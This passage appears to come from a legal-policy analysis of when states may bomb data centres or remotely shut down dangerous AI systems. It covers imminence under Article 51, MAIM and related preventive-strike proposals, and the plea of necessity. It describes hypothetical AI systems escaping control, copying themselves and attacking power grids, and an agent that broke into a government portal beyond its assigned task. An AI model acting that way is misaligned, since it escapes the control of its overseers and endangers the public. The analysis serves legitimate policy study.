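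The Panel wanted governments to take such threats to the Security Council. Its examples included terrorists about to acquire weapons of mass destruction, according to RFE/RL. The US government had hoped the Panel would explicitly support pre-emptive action and feared it would limit self-defence to actual attacks. The Los Angeles Times' *U.N. Addresses Global Security Issues* reported that the Panel recommended neither. The Panel did not define imminence.

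Annan endorsed this approach in his March 2005 report, *In Larger Freedom*. Paragraph 124 states that "imminent threats are fully covered by Article 51", and the preceding paragraphs distinguish force against imminent threats from force against latent ones. But the General Assembly did not adopt his interpretation. At the World Summit that September, it reaffirmed that the Charter was sufficient to deal with all threats to peace, without commenting on what Article 51 means.

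*Principles of International Law on the Use of Force by States* (Wilmshurst, 2005), known as the Chatham House Principles after the London institute that published it, set out a much fuller standard that October. A group of British-based lawyers and international relations scholars contributed, though the text does not necessarily represent all their views. Under Principle 4, a state may use force only when further delay would leave it unable to defend itself effectively. There must be an "irreversible emergency", which is judged by the gravity of the attack, the attacker's capability and the likelihood of any warning, as well as the time remaining before the attack.

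Daniel Bethlehem, one of the contributors and a former legal adviser to the British Foreign Office, published his own principles in 2012. They concern attacks by non-state actors such as terrorist groups. Principle 8 lists five factors for judging imminence:

- the nature and immediacy of the threat;
- the probability of an attack;
- whether the attack would belong to a continuing pattern of armed activity;
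- its likely scale and the harm it would do;
- whether the state will have another opportunity to defend itself effectively with less harm to others.

Bethlehem added that a government need not know exactly where an attack will happen or what form it will take if it has a reasonable and objective basis for thinking one is imminent. The US State Department's legal adviser endorsed Principle 8 in 2016, and Wright did the same for Britain in 2017. Australia's Attorney-General addressed the subject three months later in the University of Queensland's *The Right of Self-Defence Against*, drawing on Wright's speech. These endorsements carry more legal weight than the scholars' own texts because they show what governments believe the law is. But they come from close allies, and Wright acknowledged that other states had legitimate concerns about aggressive neighbours abusing the doctrine.

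### Time and context as measures of imminence

All these texts use the word "imminent", but in two senses. In the temporal sense, imminence depends on the time left before the attack. This fits Webster's phrase about having no moment for deliberation, and a fleet a few hours from the coast would qualify. In the other sense, which O'Meara calls "contextual imminence", time is one factor among several. A state could act some time before an attack if it had strong evidence that the attack was coming and probably no later chance to stop it.

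Britain's killing of Reyaad Khan shows why governments prefer the contextual measure of imminence. A Royal Air Force drone killed Khan, a British member of Islamic State, in Syria in August 2015. Britain told the Security Council that he had been "actively engaged in planning and directing imminent armed attacks". The government would need evidence of when a particular attack was due under a temporal measure, but under a contextual one it could also rely on his past plots and the difficulty of reaching him again. O'Meara doubts that the contextual measure is yet customary law, even though several militarily powerful states use it.

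The difference between requiring an actual attack and accepting anticipatory self-defence can matter less than it seems. Wilmshurst points out that many lawyers who require an actual attack think one has begun once preparations are well advanced and the attacker has the necessary intent and capability. Those who accept anticipatory self-defence often ask for much the same evidence. This evidence is easier to recognise with armies and terrorist cells, whose preparations differ from ordinary activity, than with AI, because training a model, renting servers and testing software can be preparation for an attack but are also everyday business for companies.

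### Applying the factors to the three cases

The table applies Bethlehem's five factors to the test cases and adds capability, which the Chatham House Principles treat separately. It assumes for now that software can commit an armed attack, which is disputed.

| Factor | Case 1: attack on the power grid | Case 2: escaped system | Case 3: rival's superintelligence project |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediacy | The attack is under way | Harm could follow within minutes of a visible sign, or never | The capability may be months away; no attack is in view |
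| Probability | Further harm is very likely | The two governments' experts disagree | It depends on what the rival later decides |
| Pattern | Repeated operations against the grid | No harm so far | No hostile act by the project |
| Scale | Serious and at least partly measurable | Anything from nothing to a catastrophe | Possibly overwhelming, but only a forecast |
| Later chance to act | Little time to prevent further damage | Could disappear if the system copies itself | Remains until the project succeeds, then could disappear |
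| Capability | Already demonstrated | Demonstrated for escaping, uncertain for an attack | Incomplete |

Case 1 meets both measures while the attack continues. If the system stopped after cutting power to one city, the acting state would have to show that another wave was coming, because self-defence does not permit punishment for the first. The pattern of conduct would help it do so. Wilmshurst notes that even some lawyers who reject anticipatory self-defence accept that a completed attack can justify a response in anticipation of the next.

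Case 3 fails the temporal measure because the forecast that superintelligence is months away doesn't indicate when the rival would use it. A government relying on the contextual measure would point to the scale of the danger and the chance that nobody could stop the project once it succeeded. However, the Chatham House Principles distinguish having a weapon of mass destruction from having only materials or components for one, and an unfinished AI project resembles the second. They also reject self-defence against a state that has such a weapon but no hostile intent. They do treat the difficulty of judging intent, and the consequences of misjudging it, as relevant to imminence, so a threat from the rival to use its system against the acting state would change the assessment considerably. Even then, Bethlehem's principles would not fit the case well, because he wrote them for attacks by non-state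 actors.

The two measures differ most in Case 2. Under the temporal measure, the acting state has no right to act today, because nobody can say that an attack is close. If the system began sending destructive commands to a power grid, the right would arise at once but might last only a few minutes. In that time, officials would have to notice the commands, identify the servers, consult lawyers and get a decision from their leaders. A missile might well arrive after the damage was done. A remote shutdown might be fast enough, but only if the state's operators already had access to the right computers.

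The contextual measure allows earlier action but gives no clear answer on whether acting in Case 2 would be lawful. The potential scale and the risk of losing the last chance favour acting, while the lack of any pattern and the disagreement over probability weigh against it. None of the published lists ranks the factors or explains how to combine them, and the choice of method could determine whether the action is lawful. If the acting state's experts think there is a 1% chance that the system will kill a million people, the expected toll is 10,000 deaths. A terrorist group with a 90% chance of killing a hundred people has an expected toll of 90. Multiplying probability by scale would therefore make the case for bombing the data centre much stronger than the case for using force against the terrorists.

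That would be a strange result for a doctrine that both Wilmshurst and Wright present as exceptional. On a better reading, the probability must first be high enough to show a real threat of attack, and the other factors then help decide when the state may respond. A one-in-a-hundred forecast would fail at the first step, however much harm the attack might do. But under the Chatham House Principles, governments should also consider whether the threatened attack would be catastrophic, so a state facing a possible AI disaster could argue that the required probability should be lower, though the texts do not settle how much lower.

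The defending state's available means also matter. Bethlehem's last factor is whether there will be later opportunities to act that would cause less harm, so a state that expected to gain remote access to the system next week would find it hard to justify a missile strike today. A state with no such prospect would reach its last chance to act sooner, so weaker hacking capabilities could give a state an earlier justification for bombing the building, which is an uncomfortable result. The Chatham House Principles allow lawyers to consider the defender's actual means, but a government should not be able to strengthen its case for a missile strike by neglecting the alternatives.

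### The objection to a last-chance test

One of Wright's questions for a British government is whether this could be its "last clear opportunity to take action". The Chatham House Principles similarly ask whether delay would leave the state unable to defend itself. Critics object that such a test can remove the imminence requirement it is supposed to interpret, because a last opportunity can come months or years before an attack. The best time to stop a weapons programme, for instance, is often before the weapon exists.

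Rights Watch (UK)'s *Most significant shift in a generation* made a version of this objection to Wright's speech, arguing that an imminent threat must be immediate, specific and identifiable, and that the British position dangerously eroded legal limits. Just Security's *The United Kingdom's "Modern Law of Self-Defence"* said the speech did not distinguish between two very different interpretations of imminence and so left Britain's position less clear than before. O'Meara, who is more sympathetic to flexibility, concludes that contextual imminence is in effect another name for necessity. The Chatham House Principles come close to this view. They state that necessity will determine imminence, but keep imminence as an additional criterion to emphasise how much justification early force requires.

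The Hoover Institution published the opposite criticism, that the High-level Panel's insistence on imminence was unrealistic. On this view, gravity and probability matter more to governments than timing, and no responsible official would wait if a rogue state or terrorist group were planning a nuclear strike. The example is persuasive partly because it assumes a plan to attack. In Cases 2 and 3, the acting state cannot show that such a plan exists.

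Defenders of the last-chance test can likewise reply to its critics that a closing window need not be sufficient by itself. The Chatham House Principles also require an attacker with the intention and capability to attack. O'Meara requires a positively identified future attack that only force can reasonably stop, and excludes latent threats, however grave. The Tallinn Manual, a 2013 study by legal experts on cyber warfare, requires the attacker to be clearly committed to launching an attack. Wright also denied that a state may use force to prevent a threat from materialising.

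This reply is convincing only if governments prove intent and capability separately. Otherwise, a state could argue that it cannot wait for evidence of intent because it might lose its last chance to act. Bethlehem's allowance for uncertainty about the target and form of an attack makes this argument easier to make. Wright defended that allowance by pointing to plotters with a proven record of attacks, who are often opportunists without fixed plans. An AI system that has never harmed anyone has no comparable record, so uncertainty about its plans may mean that it has no plan.

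### Whether an AI system or its developer can intend an attack

The requirement that someone intend to attack is easiest to apply when people direct the system. If a terrorist group told an AI agent to destroy a power station, lawyers could look at the group's plans and treat the agent as its weapon. A developer that built a system to attack another country would also meet the requirement. In Case 2, however, the developer presumably wants to regain control of its system. It does not intend to attack and cannot decide whether an attack happens. It might be liable for damage caused by its carelessness, but carelessness is different from planning an attack.

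The alternative is to attribute the intention to the system itself. International law has no settled rule for this. One could apply a functional test: whether the system is pursuing a plan that would cause the effects of an armed attack, has the means to carry it out and has taken steps towards doing so. Evidence might include logs of its reasoning or commands it had prepared for a power grid. One could apply this test without deciding whether a machine has a mind. It would also cover a system that has no hostility towards its victims but causes destruction as a step towards some other goal.

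The Medicare incident shows how hard it could be to find evidence that an attack is imminent. An investigator who knew only the agent's assigned research task would have had no reason to expect it to break into a government portal. Knowing that a system can cause harm, or has acted unexpectedly before, doesn't establish that it is planning to attack a particular country. If a system had escaped, investigators might not have its current instructions or access to the computers running it.

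Some lawyers would avoid the problem by denying that an armed attack requires intention. They look at the scale and effects of the force, so a mistaken or automated attack can still qualify. This helps in Case 1, where there are already effects to examine. It helps much less before an attack, because the acting state still needs a reason to believe that one is coming. For human attackers, that reason is usually their intentions. For an AI system, it could be a technical prediction of how the software will behave, but the prediction would need to be good enough for other governments to accept. In Case 2, the host state's own experts reject the prediction.

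Case 3 raises a simpler problem. The rival government can form an intention to attack, and its superintelligence project may soon give it the capability, but developing a powerful system doesn't show that the government has decided to use it against anyone. If the acting state instead fears that the system will escape and attack on its own, it faces the difficulty of Case 2, with the added problem that the system does not yet exist.

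Grimal and Pollard, in *Embodied Artificial Intelligence and Jus ad Bellum Necessity*, argue that AI could eventually make much earlier action lawful by predicting threats more accurately than people can. They propose letting a military AI authorise force against a threat that is not imminent. In their example, a system in 2021 identifies a danger that may materialise in 2029. It would work through the possible moves in between, like a chess engine working through an entire game, to calculate whether force would be the last resort in 2029, and could act earlier if that would probably cause less harm. They acknowledge that the proposal is highly controversial.

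Chess is a poor comparison because both players can see the whole board and the rules do not change. A rival government may cancel its AI project, accept inspections or replace its leaders, and after an attack in 2021 no one could find out whether the government would have done so by 2029. Better forecasts could strengthen a state's evidence that an attack is close, but using them to justify force years in advance would mean accepting a right to use force preventively, which the High-level Panel, Wilmshurst and Wright all rejected.

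## Force to prevent an AI catastrophe before it is imminent

Preventive force is force against a threat that is not yet imminent but may become so. Some people who fear advanced AI think governments may need to use it, because even under the more flexible measure of imminence they could have to wait until it is too late. The argument matters most in Case 3, where a rival government's project has attacked nobody, but it also applies to the escaped system in Case 2. Most governments and lawyers who have addressed the question deny that international law gives states a right to use preventive force.

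### The argument that there may be no later moment

A state that waits too long to defend itself may lose a fleet or a city, but it can usually still fight back. Supporters of preventive force argue that superintelligence could make fighting back impossible, because the first government to control it might become too powerful for anyone to resist.

*AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) argues that a state with sole access to superhuman AI scientists could develop new weapons much faster than its rivals and might even find a way to defeat their nuclear deterrents. Hendrycks and Khoja, who both work at the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, do not think a promise to use the technology peacefully would help, since Russia, for example, would not trust such a promise from the United States. They therefore expect powerful states to see a rival's sole possession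 of superintelligence as an imminent threat to their existence.

The danger could also arrive suddenly. Hendrycks and Khoja think this would most plausibly happen through an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do all the research needed to build their successors. The policy researchers Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney doubted that one state could gain a decisive advantage, since the United States and China are probably only months apart. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a recursion could turn a short lead into an enormous one. It could also end in a loss of control, because people would supervise very little of the work. A state that cannot show that its rival plans an attack could cite the risk of losing control instead, since that risk does not depend on anyone's hostile intentions.

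If this is right, the last good moment to act could come before the rival has decided to attack anyone, and perhaps before the superintelligence exists. But even an analyst who discusses bombing data centres disputes the premise. *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), which Jacob Stokes wrote for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, concludes that building artificial general intelligence (AGI) would not automatically make a country dominant, because the country would still have to turn the technology into wealth and power, and might fail. Stokes defines AGI as AI that performs at a human level on a wide variety of tasks. That is a lower bar than superintelligence, so his conclusion does not flatly contradict Hendrycks and Khoja's, but it suggests that rivals might have time to defend themselves after AGI exists.

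### The 2002 National Security Strategy

The legal argument for using force before a threat is imminent predates the debate about AI. The National Security Strategy that George W. Bush's administration published in September 2002 acknowledged that lawyers had often allowed pre-emption only against an imminent threat, typically a visible mobilisation of armies, navies and air forces. Terrorists and hostile states with weapons of mass destruction might give no such warning, so the strategy proposed to "adapt the concept of imminent threat" to them. It added that a greater threat strengthens the case for acting early, even if the time and place of the attack are uncertain.

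Bush had argued the same at the West Point military academy that June, saying that a country that waits for threats to materialise fully will have waited too long. His administration called this pre-emption, but lawyers would usually call it prevention, because it extended to threats where no particular attack was foreseen.

The strategy makes a legal argument, since it claims to update an existing rule. Two of its points reappear in the debate about AI: the old warning signs may be missing, and the scale of the harm can justify force even when its timing is uncertain. However, the strategy assumed that its targets, terrorists and what it called rogue states, were hostile. A company whose system has escaped may not be hostile, and neither may a government that wants superintelligence mainly to make itself richer.

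The claim did not win general acceptance. When the United States invaded Iraq in 2003, its formal letter to the Security Council relied mainly on earlier Council resolutions, so other states never had to accept or reject preventive self-defence as the legal basis. Inspectors later found no stockpiles of the weapons that had made the threat seem urgent. The UN's High-level Panel rejected unilateral preventive action because "[a]llowing one to so act is to allow all." The 2006 American strategy kept the doctrine, but Barack Obama's 2010 edition did not repeat it.

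### Yudkowsky's proposal for airstrikes

In a March 2023 article in *TIME* magazine, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, made the best-known proposal for striking data centres. He argued that if anyone built superhuman AI under anything like present conditions, everyone on Earth would most likely die. He wanted governments to shut down all large computing clusters, cap the computing power that anyone may use to train AI, and make no exceptions for their own armed forces. International agreements would keep the banned work from moving abroad.

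Yudkowsky proposed airstrikes as a way to enforce an international moratorium on large training runs. If intelligence showed that a country outside the agreement was building a cluster, he wrote, other governments should fear a shooting war less than a breach of the moratorium, and should be willing to destroy the site from the air. He also wanted nuclear-armed allies to accept some risk of a nuclear exchange if necessary to prevent large training runs. People who summarise the article as a call to bomb data centres often leave out the agreement, which was the main part of his plan.

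The agreement doesn't solve the legal problem because the article's example of a target is a country that never joined it and so would not be bound by it. The article gives no other legal basis for the strike. In its draft Article XII, which came out two and a half years later, MIRI tries to supply one by citing Article 51.

### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

In March 2025 Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, published *Superintelligence Strategy*, which introduced Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). The name comes from mutual assured destruction, the Cold War situation in which each superpower could destroy the other even after absorbing a first strike. Under MAIM, a state that tries to gain sole control of the most powerful AI can expect its rivals to sabotage the project.

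The sabotage could range from covert cyberattacks to strikes on data centres. Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* also includes strikes on the energy infrastructure that AI training needs. The three authors present MAIM as a description of a deterrent relationship that already exists between AI powers, not as a call to attack anyone. Hendrycks and Khoja think this relationship exists because large data centres give off too much heat to hide easily underground, security at most AI companies is lax, and a powerful state could block the supply of advanced chips for months or years. Protecting a project against all of this would take time and money that its developers need to stay competitive.

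It is hard to tell from the published wording how far this is only a description. The paper says states may *threaten* to sabotage a rival's project, while *On the Rationality of Deterring ASI*, an online summary, says they may preventively sabotage it. Hendrycks and Khoja go beyond description by recommending that states work out a ladder of increasingly severe responses, tie their threats to especially risky work, and avoid protecting data centres so heavily that rivals see it as an escalation. They also write that disruption "would clearly be warranted" if a rival let a huge fleet of AI systems design the next generation without human involvement.

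Article 2(4) of the UN Charter bans both the threat and the use of force. In its 1996 advisory opinion on nuclear weapons, the International Court of Justice said that declaring a readiness to use force is unlawful if using that force would be unlawful. A government that threatened to bomb a rival's data centre if the rival began recursive self-improvement of its AI could therefore breach the Charter, even if the threat worked and no strike followed. A threat of cyber interference that falls short of force would not breach Article 2(4), though it might breach other rules.

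Hendrycks and Khoja use several legal terms, including "self-defense", "proportionate" and "imminent threat", but do not cite any rule on the use of force. They call a threat imminent when a rival may soon have a dangerous capability, whereas lawyers mean that an attack is close. When the RAND Corporation researcher Iskander Rehman and his colleagues called threats of sabotage unilateral and coercive, Hendrycks and Khoja replied that this mistakes self-defence for aggression, because the rival is the one seeking total dominance. But the UN Charter allows self-defence against an armed attack, and no court has treated an attempt to become dominant as one.

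They also predict that norms will adapt once officials understand the danger, noting that mutual assured destruction would have sounded absurd in 1930. But the ban on force is a peremptory rule, so a few nuclear powers cannot change it by agreeing among themselves. Only a later rule of the same rank, accepted by the international community of states as a whole, can modify it. The nuclear comparison is also weakened because a threat to retaliate after a nuclear attack is much easier to reconcile with Article 51 than a threat to strike first. Hendrycks and Khoja accept that MAIM involves pre-emption while nuclear deterrence involves retaliation, and they compare MAIM to American action against Iran's nuclear programme.

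### The Stokes report and its press coverage

Stokes, who worked on national security in the Obama administration, discussed the possibility of the United States bombing Chinese data centres in *Superpowers and AGI*, published on 27 August 2026. Within days, newspapers and websites reported that he wanted the United States to consider such strikes, but his proposal was more cautious than some headlines suggested.

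CNAS's summary of the report considers what Washington and Beijing might do if AGI were imminent or already existed, without predicting that it will arrive. Its nine recommendations include diplomatic channels with China and better ways to track progress towards AGI. The one closest to a strike is a "scenario exercise" in which officials would explore when and how Washington might prevent China from building AGI. Another is to prepare to reverse engineer or steal the technology if China gets it first.

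The passages about attacks are in the body of the report. Wilkins (2026), in *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes*, quotes Stokes as writing that a lagging state *could* try to sabotage the leader's systems by infiltration or cyberattack, and that cyberattacks "might not provoke large-scale retaliation". TechRadar's *Bomb Chinese data centers to prevent development of AGI* quotes the same words about sabotage but introduces them as something the United States *should* do. Both articles also portray Stokes as treating AGI as inevitable, although his own summary explicitly avoids that judgment.

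TechRadar quotes him as calling missiles and bombs the final option, and the one that would be "the most dangerous and carry the most escalation risk". He included strikes before China had AGI as well as after, so this is preventive force in the strict sense. At an online event in early September, he said that agencies including the Defense Department and the National Security Agency should start working out what intelligence they would need to justify such actions. He was calling for planning rather than an attack, but a government that has chosen its targets and weapons in advance may find an attack easier to order.

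Neither the summary nor the passages quoted in the press contain a legal argument for a strike. The only legal claim in the coverage is Stokes's reported view that taking China's AGI technology would be justified "legally and normatively" because China had allegedly stolen American intellectual property. Even if that argument is sound, an earlier theft would not justify a strike.

| Proposal | What would trigger action | Means | Legal argument for force |
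|---|---|---|---|
| National Security Strategy, 2002 | Terrorists or hostile states seeking weapons of mass destruction | Military force | A wider reading of imminence |
| Yudkowsky, 2023 | A country outside the agreement builds a large computing cluster | Airstrike | None |
| MAIM, 2025 | A rival's bid for sole control of superintelligence, especially a recursion | Sabotage, from covert cyberattacks to strikes on data centres | The language of self-defence, with no rule cited |
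| Stokes, 2026 | China is close to AGI or has it | Sabotage and cyberattack, with bombing as a last resort | None in the summary or the quoted passages |

### An illustration of when a strike would pay

The AI proposals depend less on law than on a judgment that a strike would do little harm compared with the harm it might prevent. A simple calculation with invented numbers shows how that judgment works. Let *p* be the probability that the threat is real, *s* the probability that a strike now would stop it, and *r* the probability that the acting state could still stop it after waiting. Let *L* be the harm if nobody stops the threat and *C* the harm from the strike itself, in the same units.

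If the state strikes, it loses *C* for certain and still faces an expected harm of *p*(1 − *s*)*L*. If it waits, the expected harm is *p*(1 − *r*)*L*. Striking therefore has the lower expected loss when *p*(*s* − *r*)*L* is greater than *C*. In the table, the strike is certain to work (*s* = 1) and *C* is 10.

| Harm (*L*) | Chance that waiting still works (*r*) | Strike pays if *p* exceeds |
|---|---|---|
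| 1,000 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| 1,000 | 0.1 | about 0.011 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.9 | 0.0001 |

In the first row, the state will probably get another chance, so it should use force only if the threat is at least 10% likely to be real. In the second row, it is unlikely to get another chance, so a probability of just over 1% is enough. Imminence roughly tracks *r*, because a state usually has fewer ways to stop an attack as the attack gets closer. Supporters of preventive force can point out that the match is imperfect. If a rival's project would be unstoppable once it succeeded, *r* could fall close to zero while any attack was still years away, and a rule based only on how soon the attack would come would not account for this.

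The third row supports the other side, because the calculation favours a strike if there is one chance in 10,000 that the threat is real, even though the state very probably has time to wait. No intelligence agency can reliably tell a probability of one in 10,000 from one in a million. Since people who fear human extinction can set *L* as high as they like, they can justify a strike on almost no evidence. The American journalist Ron Suskind reported in 2006 that Vice-President Dick Cheney had used this reasoning after the 2001 attacks, saying that if there was a 1% chance that Pakistani scientists were helping al-Qaeda build a nuclear weapon, the government had to respond as if it were certain.

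The result is also very sensitive to *C*. If bombing the data centre of a nuclear-armed rival carries a 1% risk of a war as destructive as the catastrophe itself, that adds 10,000 to *C* in the third row and raises the required probability back to about 0.1. A government that uses an enormous figure for the danger from AI but leaves out the danger of war makes the strike look a thousand times easier to justify than it is. It may make a similar mistake if it ignores deaths in the host state because the victims are not its own citizens.

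A remote shutdown would probably have a lower *C* than a missile. If its *C* were 1 and it worked just as reliably, the threshold in the first row would fall from 0.1 to 0.01. The value of *s* also matters, because destroying one building may not stop the project if the developer keeps copies of the model elsewhere. A strike is never worthwhile when it is no more likely to work than waiting.

Some lawyers have wanted the law to move in this direction. John Yoo, who had worked in George W. Bush's Justice Department, argued in 2004 that the probability and size of an attack should count as well as its timing. The usual objection is that governments would choose these numbers themselves, in secret and while frightened. Requiring an attack to be imminent will sometimes forbid a strike that would have been worth it, but other states can check whether an attack is imminent more easily than they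 can check a government's estimate of *L*.

### Objections to preventive strikes

If one state may act on its own forecast, its rivals may do the same. TechRadar asked whether China would be justified in bombing American data centres for its own preservation. American companies currently lead in frontier AI, so a right to strike whoever is closest to superintelligence would threaten the United States first. *Military strikes on China's data centers?*, an editorial in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, warned that the global digital order would collapse if governments could label any country's supercomputers, chip plants or power grids a strategic threat. That warning is fair, although the editorial's comparison of the Stokes report to terrorism is overdone.

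Hendrycks and Khoja would accept part of this objection, because they want rival projects to stay vulnerable to each other. That vulnerability may well discourage two cautious superpowers from racing, but a legal right would belong to every state, including those with poor intelligence or an old grudge. It would also be hard to confine to AI, since a government could make the same argument about a foreign laboratory that studies dangerous viruses.

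Rivals may also misjudge how far a project has got. Rehman and his colleagues warned that poor intelligence could lead to premature attacks, and another critic, Jason Ross Arnold, noted that a sudden jump in capability could take states by surprise. Hendrycks and Khoja agree, but argue that any race to superintelligence has these problems, whether or not anyone adopts MAIM. They propose more transparency, including ways to verify where chips are and AI-assisted inspections of data centres. This is a reasonable defence of MAIM as a policy, but it doesn't help a government that has to justify a strike before those measures exist, and uncertainty still weakens that government's evidence even if it is unavoidable.

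A related dispute concerns red lines, the thresholds that would trigger sabotage. Hendrycks and Khoja's main red line is an intelligence recursion. David Abecassis, who helped draft MIRI's treaty, objected that a recursion might take only days or weeks, leaving rivals no time to respond. They answer that most projections allow months or years, and that inspections could support earlier red lines if those projections are wrong. They also think some vagueness is useful. American generals have suggested that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, and rivals seem unwilling to test where that threshold is. They add that the law works despite using imprecise terms like "reasonable".

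The legal comparison is not very convincing. "Reasonable" works in domestic law because courts have decided thousands of cases on its meaning, and a person who guesses wrong usually faces damages or a fine. There is no comparable case law on AI projects, and a government that guesses wrong could lose a data centre and the people in it. The point of full automation is also hard to observe, because companies hand research over to AI gradually. Hendrycks and Khoja admit that a bare threshold such as "AGI" would be too vague to deter anyone. This vagueness is a problem for planners who take up Stokes's scenario exercise, because CNAS acknowledges that AGI might emerge without a clear or observable moment.

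Critics also doubt that the threat of sabotage would deter states. Rehman and Abecassis both argued that a state that gives up its project loses about as much as one whose project is sabotaged, so it might as well continue and hope to avoid sabotage. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the threat could still push the state towards less risky methods and force it to spend money on protection. They think that if it protected its data centres and refused to negotiate, this would amply confirm its belligerent intentions. That inference seems unsafe, because a government that has heard its rivals discuss bombing its data centres has an obvious defensive reason to protect them. Its rivals would be treating its response to their threat as evidence for carrying the threat out.

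The most serious objection is the risk of escalation. William Hartung, an arms analyst at the Project on Government Oversight, a Washington non-profit, said that striking Chinese data centres over how China might use them would be "the height of recklessness" and could start a war between two nuclear powers. Hendrycks and Khoja think that having no agreed steps would be more dangerous. They argue that a state such as Russia might prefer a preventive war if it had lost hope of disrupting or copying its rivals' work, and that a series of smaller actions would give both sides time to talk. But this depends on the target seeing each act of sabotage as a limited warning rather than the start of a larger attack. They also say that MAIM can work even if nobody knows who carried out the sabotage, but a state that wants to claim self-defence cannot stay anonymous, because Article 51 requires it to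 report what it has done.

*The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026), published by RAND, proposes an alternative to stopping the rival. The United States would make itself more resilient and develop ways to counter a rival's AI, drawing on what stabilised the nuclear rivalry of the Cold War. In the terms of the illustration, this would raise *r* and lower *L*, so even a government that trusted the calculation would have less reason to strike. The strategy would do little against a superintelligence as powerful as the one Hendrycks and Khoja describe, but it is lawful, and a government can start on it without knowing how close its rivals are.

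## Shutting systems down under necessity or countermeasures

A government that can reach a dangerous AI system over the internet may be able to stop it without using force. It would not have to show that an armed attack was under way or imminent, but it would still need a legal ground if the shutdown breached another duty it owes the host state. The main possible grounds are necessity, which covers acts to avert a grave peril, and countermeasures, which respond to a wrongful act by the host state.

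### Whether a remote shutdown breaches any rule

A shutdown that only halts a program is probably not a use of force. Lawyers usually ask whether a cyber operation's effects are comparable to those of conventional weapons, and a shutdown that the company can reverse the next morning has no such effects. The answer may change if the shutdown does lasting harm. Arimatsu and Schmitt (2021) point out in *The Plea of Necessity* that an operation can count as force without destroying anything or hurting anyone, for instance by permanently disabling its target. This matters particularly for the United States, which treats every use of force as an armed attack. If an American shutdown counted as force, the host state could cite the US position to justify responding with force.

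Even a shutdown that falls short of force may violate the host state's sovereignty, meaning its exclusive authority over its own territory. Kurosaki (2026), in *The AI Sovereignty Paradox*, sorts governments' positions into three camps. France and the African Union, which has 55 member states, regard any unauthorised access by a state to computers on another's territory as a breach, whatever its effects. Most Western governments, like the second edition of the Tallinn Manual (2017), require physical damage, a loss of functionality or interference with inherently governmental functions. Britain does not accept that a separate rule of sovereignty exists yet and relies instead on the ban on intervening in other states' affairs, while the United States avoids committing itself.

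Under the effects-based view, a computer that needs new parts has clearly lost functionality, but lawyers disagree about one that needs only a restart. A shutdown that damages nothing might still interfere with a governmental function, because stopping a dangerous machine in a private building is normally a job for the local authorities. The Tallinn Manual gives a similar example, in which police take over criminals' servers abroad without the other state's consent. Britain designated data centres as critical national infrastructure in 2024, and Tsvetelina van Benthem suggests in EJIL: Talk!'s *Two nodes of interaction between AI and the obligation to respect state* (2026) that such designations may also affect how the duty to respect sovereignty applies.

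| What the operators do | Use of force? | Breach of sovereignty for France and the African Union? | Breach on the effects-based view? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halt a program that the company can restart | Probably not | Yes | Arguable |
| Delete the model or lock the computers for good | Possibly | Yes | Probably |
| Make the chips overheat and fail | Probably, if the damage is serious | Yes | Yes |

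Kurosaki thinks that customary law is moving towards the strict position. States that break into foreign networks have resisted it, but some of them now own valuable AI models that they want to protect. Accepting it would still limit what they can do. Japan, Kurosaki's own country, has authorised "remote access and neutralization measures" against hostile computers, and the effects-based view gives it room to use them. An impressive number of governments have declared for the strict rule, but custom also depends on what states do, and many of them hack one another constantly. Kurosaki replies that a state doesn't weaken the rule by hacking and then denying it. Either way, a cautious state should assume that it needs a legal excuse for shutting down a system abroad. If it claimed that its shutdown broke no rule, it would struggle to object when a rival switched off one of its own data centres.

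### The conditions in Article 25

The International Law Commission set out the plea of necessity in Article 25 of its articles on state responsibility. The acting state must meet all of these conditions:

- one of its essential interests is at stake;
- a grave and imminent peril threatens that interest;
- the breach is the only way to protect it;
- the breach does not seriously impair an essential interest of the states that hold the right, or of the international community as a whole;
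- the acting state has not contributed to the situation.

The plea also fails if the duty in question excludes it. Under the article, a state may not plead necessity unless it meets the conditions. The Commission had already chosen this negative wording in its 1980 draft to show that the plea was exceptional. Some governments remained wary, and in 1998 Britain warned that the plea would be open to very serious abuse (Lahmann 2023, *The Plea of Necessity in Cyber Emergencies*).

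Several governments have since accepted that states may plead necessity in cyber emergencies. CCDCOE's *Plea of necessity*, a web page from the NATO-accredited cyber defence centre in Tallinn, collects statements that the Czech Republic, France, Germany, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Sweden and Switzerland published between 2019 and 2024. Germany would let a state act before it has established where an operation came from. The Czech Republic and the Netherlands accept that the harm need not be physical. France says that any measures must remain peaceful. None of the statements mentions AI, and all eight governments are wealthy democracies, so not much can be inferred about what China or most African states would accept.

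Rule 26 of the Tallinn Manual restates the plea in language that sounds more permissive, setting out when a state "may act". Its text omits the conditions about other states' essential interests and the acting state's own contribution to the situation, although the commentary restores them. Schaller (2017), in *Beyond Self-Defense and Countermeasures*, does not think the wording changes the substance. He is more troubled by the Manual's claim to restate existing law, because he knew of no case in which a state had invoked necessity against a cyber operation. The precedents concern matters such as unpaid debts, seal hunting and oil spills. He also fears that governments will use the plea as a pretext for interfering with foreign computers, and so escalate conflicts.

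### Acting when no state is to blame

Because a plea of necessity requires no wrongdoing, it suits emergencies in which nobody yet knows who is responsible. Lahmann imagines malware raising the pressure in a Norwegian gas pipeline. Engineers trace it to a server near Moscow but cannot tell who owns it, and the pipe may burst within hours. If Norway destroys the server remotely and pleads necessity, it does not have to prove that Russia sent the malware or failed to stop it. Norway's government has likewise said, in general terms, that a state may under some conditions disrupt infrastructure in a third country used for an unlawful cyber operation.

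Arimatsu and Schmitt argue that governments have overlooked the plea of necessity for too long. It can apply when lawyers cannot agree whether a cyber operation is an armed attack, when the attacker is a private group, or when the attack breaks no clear rule. The danger must be grave, but nobody has suggested that it must be as serious as an armed attack. Schmitt also led the work on the Tallinn Manual, so the article is not independent support for the Manual's reading. Its main point still applies directly to an AI system that no government controls. The legal question would be how dangerous the system is, and the acting state could postpone the argument about who is responsible.

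### When a distant danger is imminent

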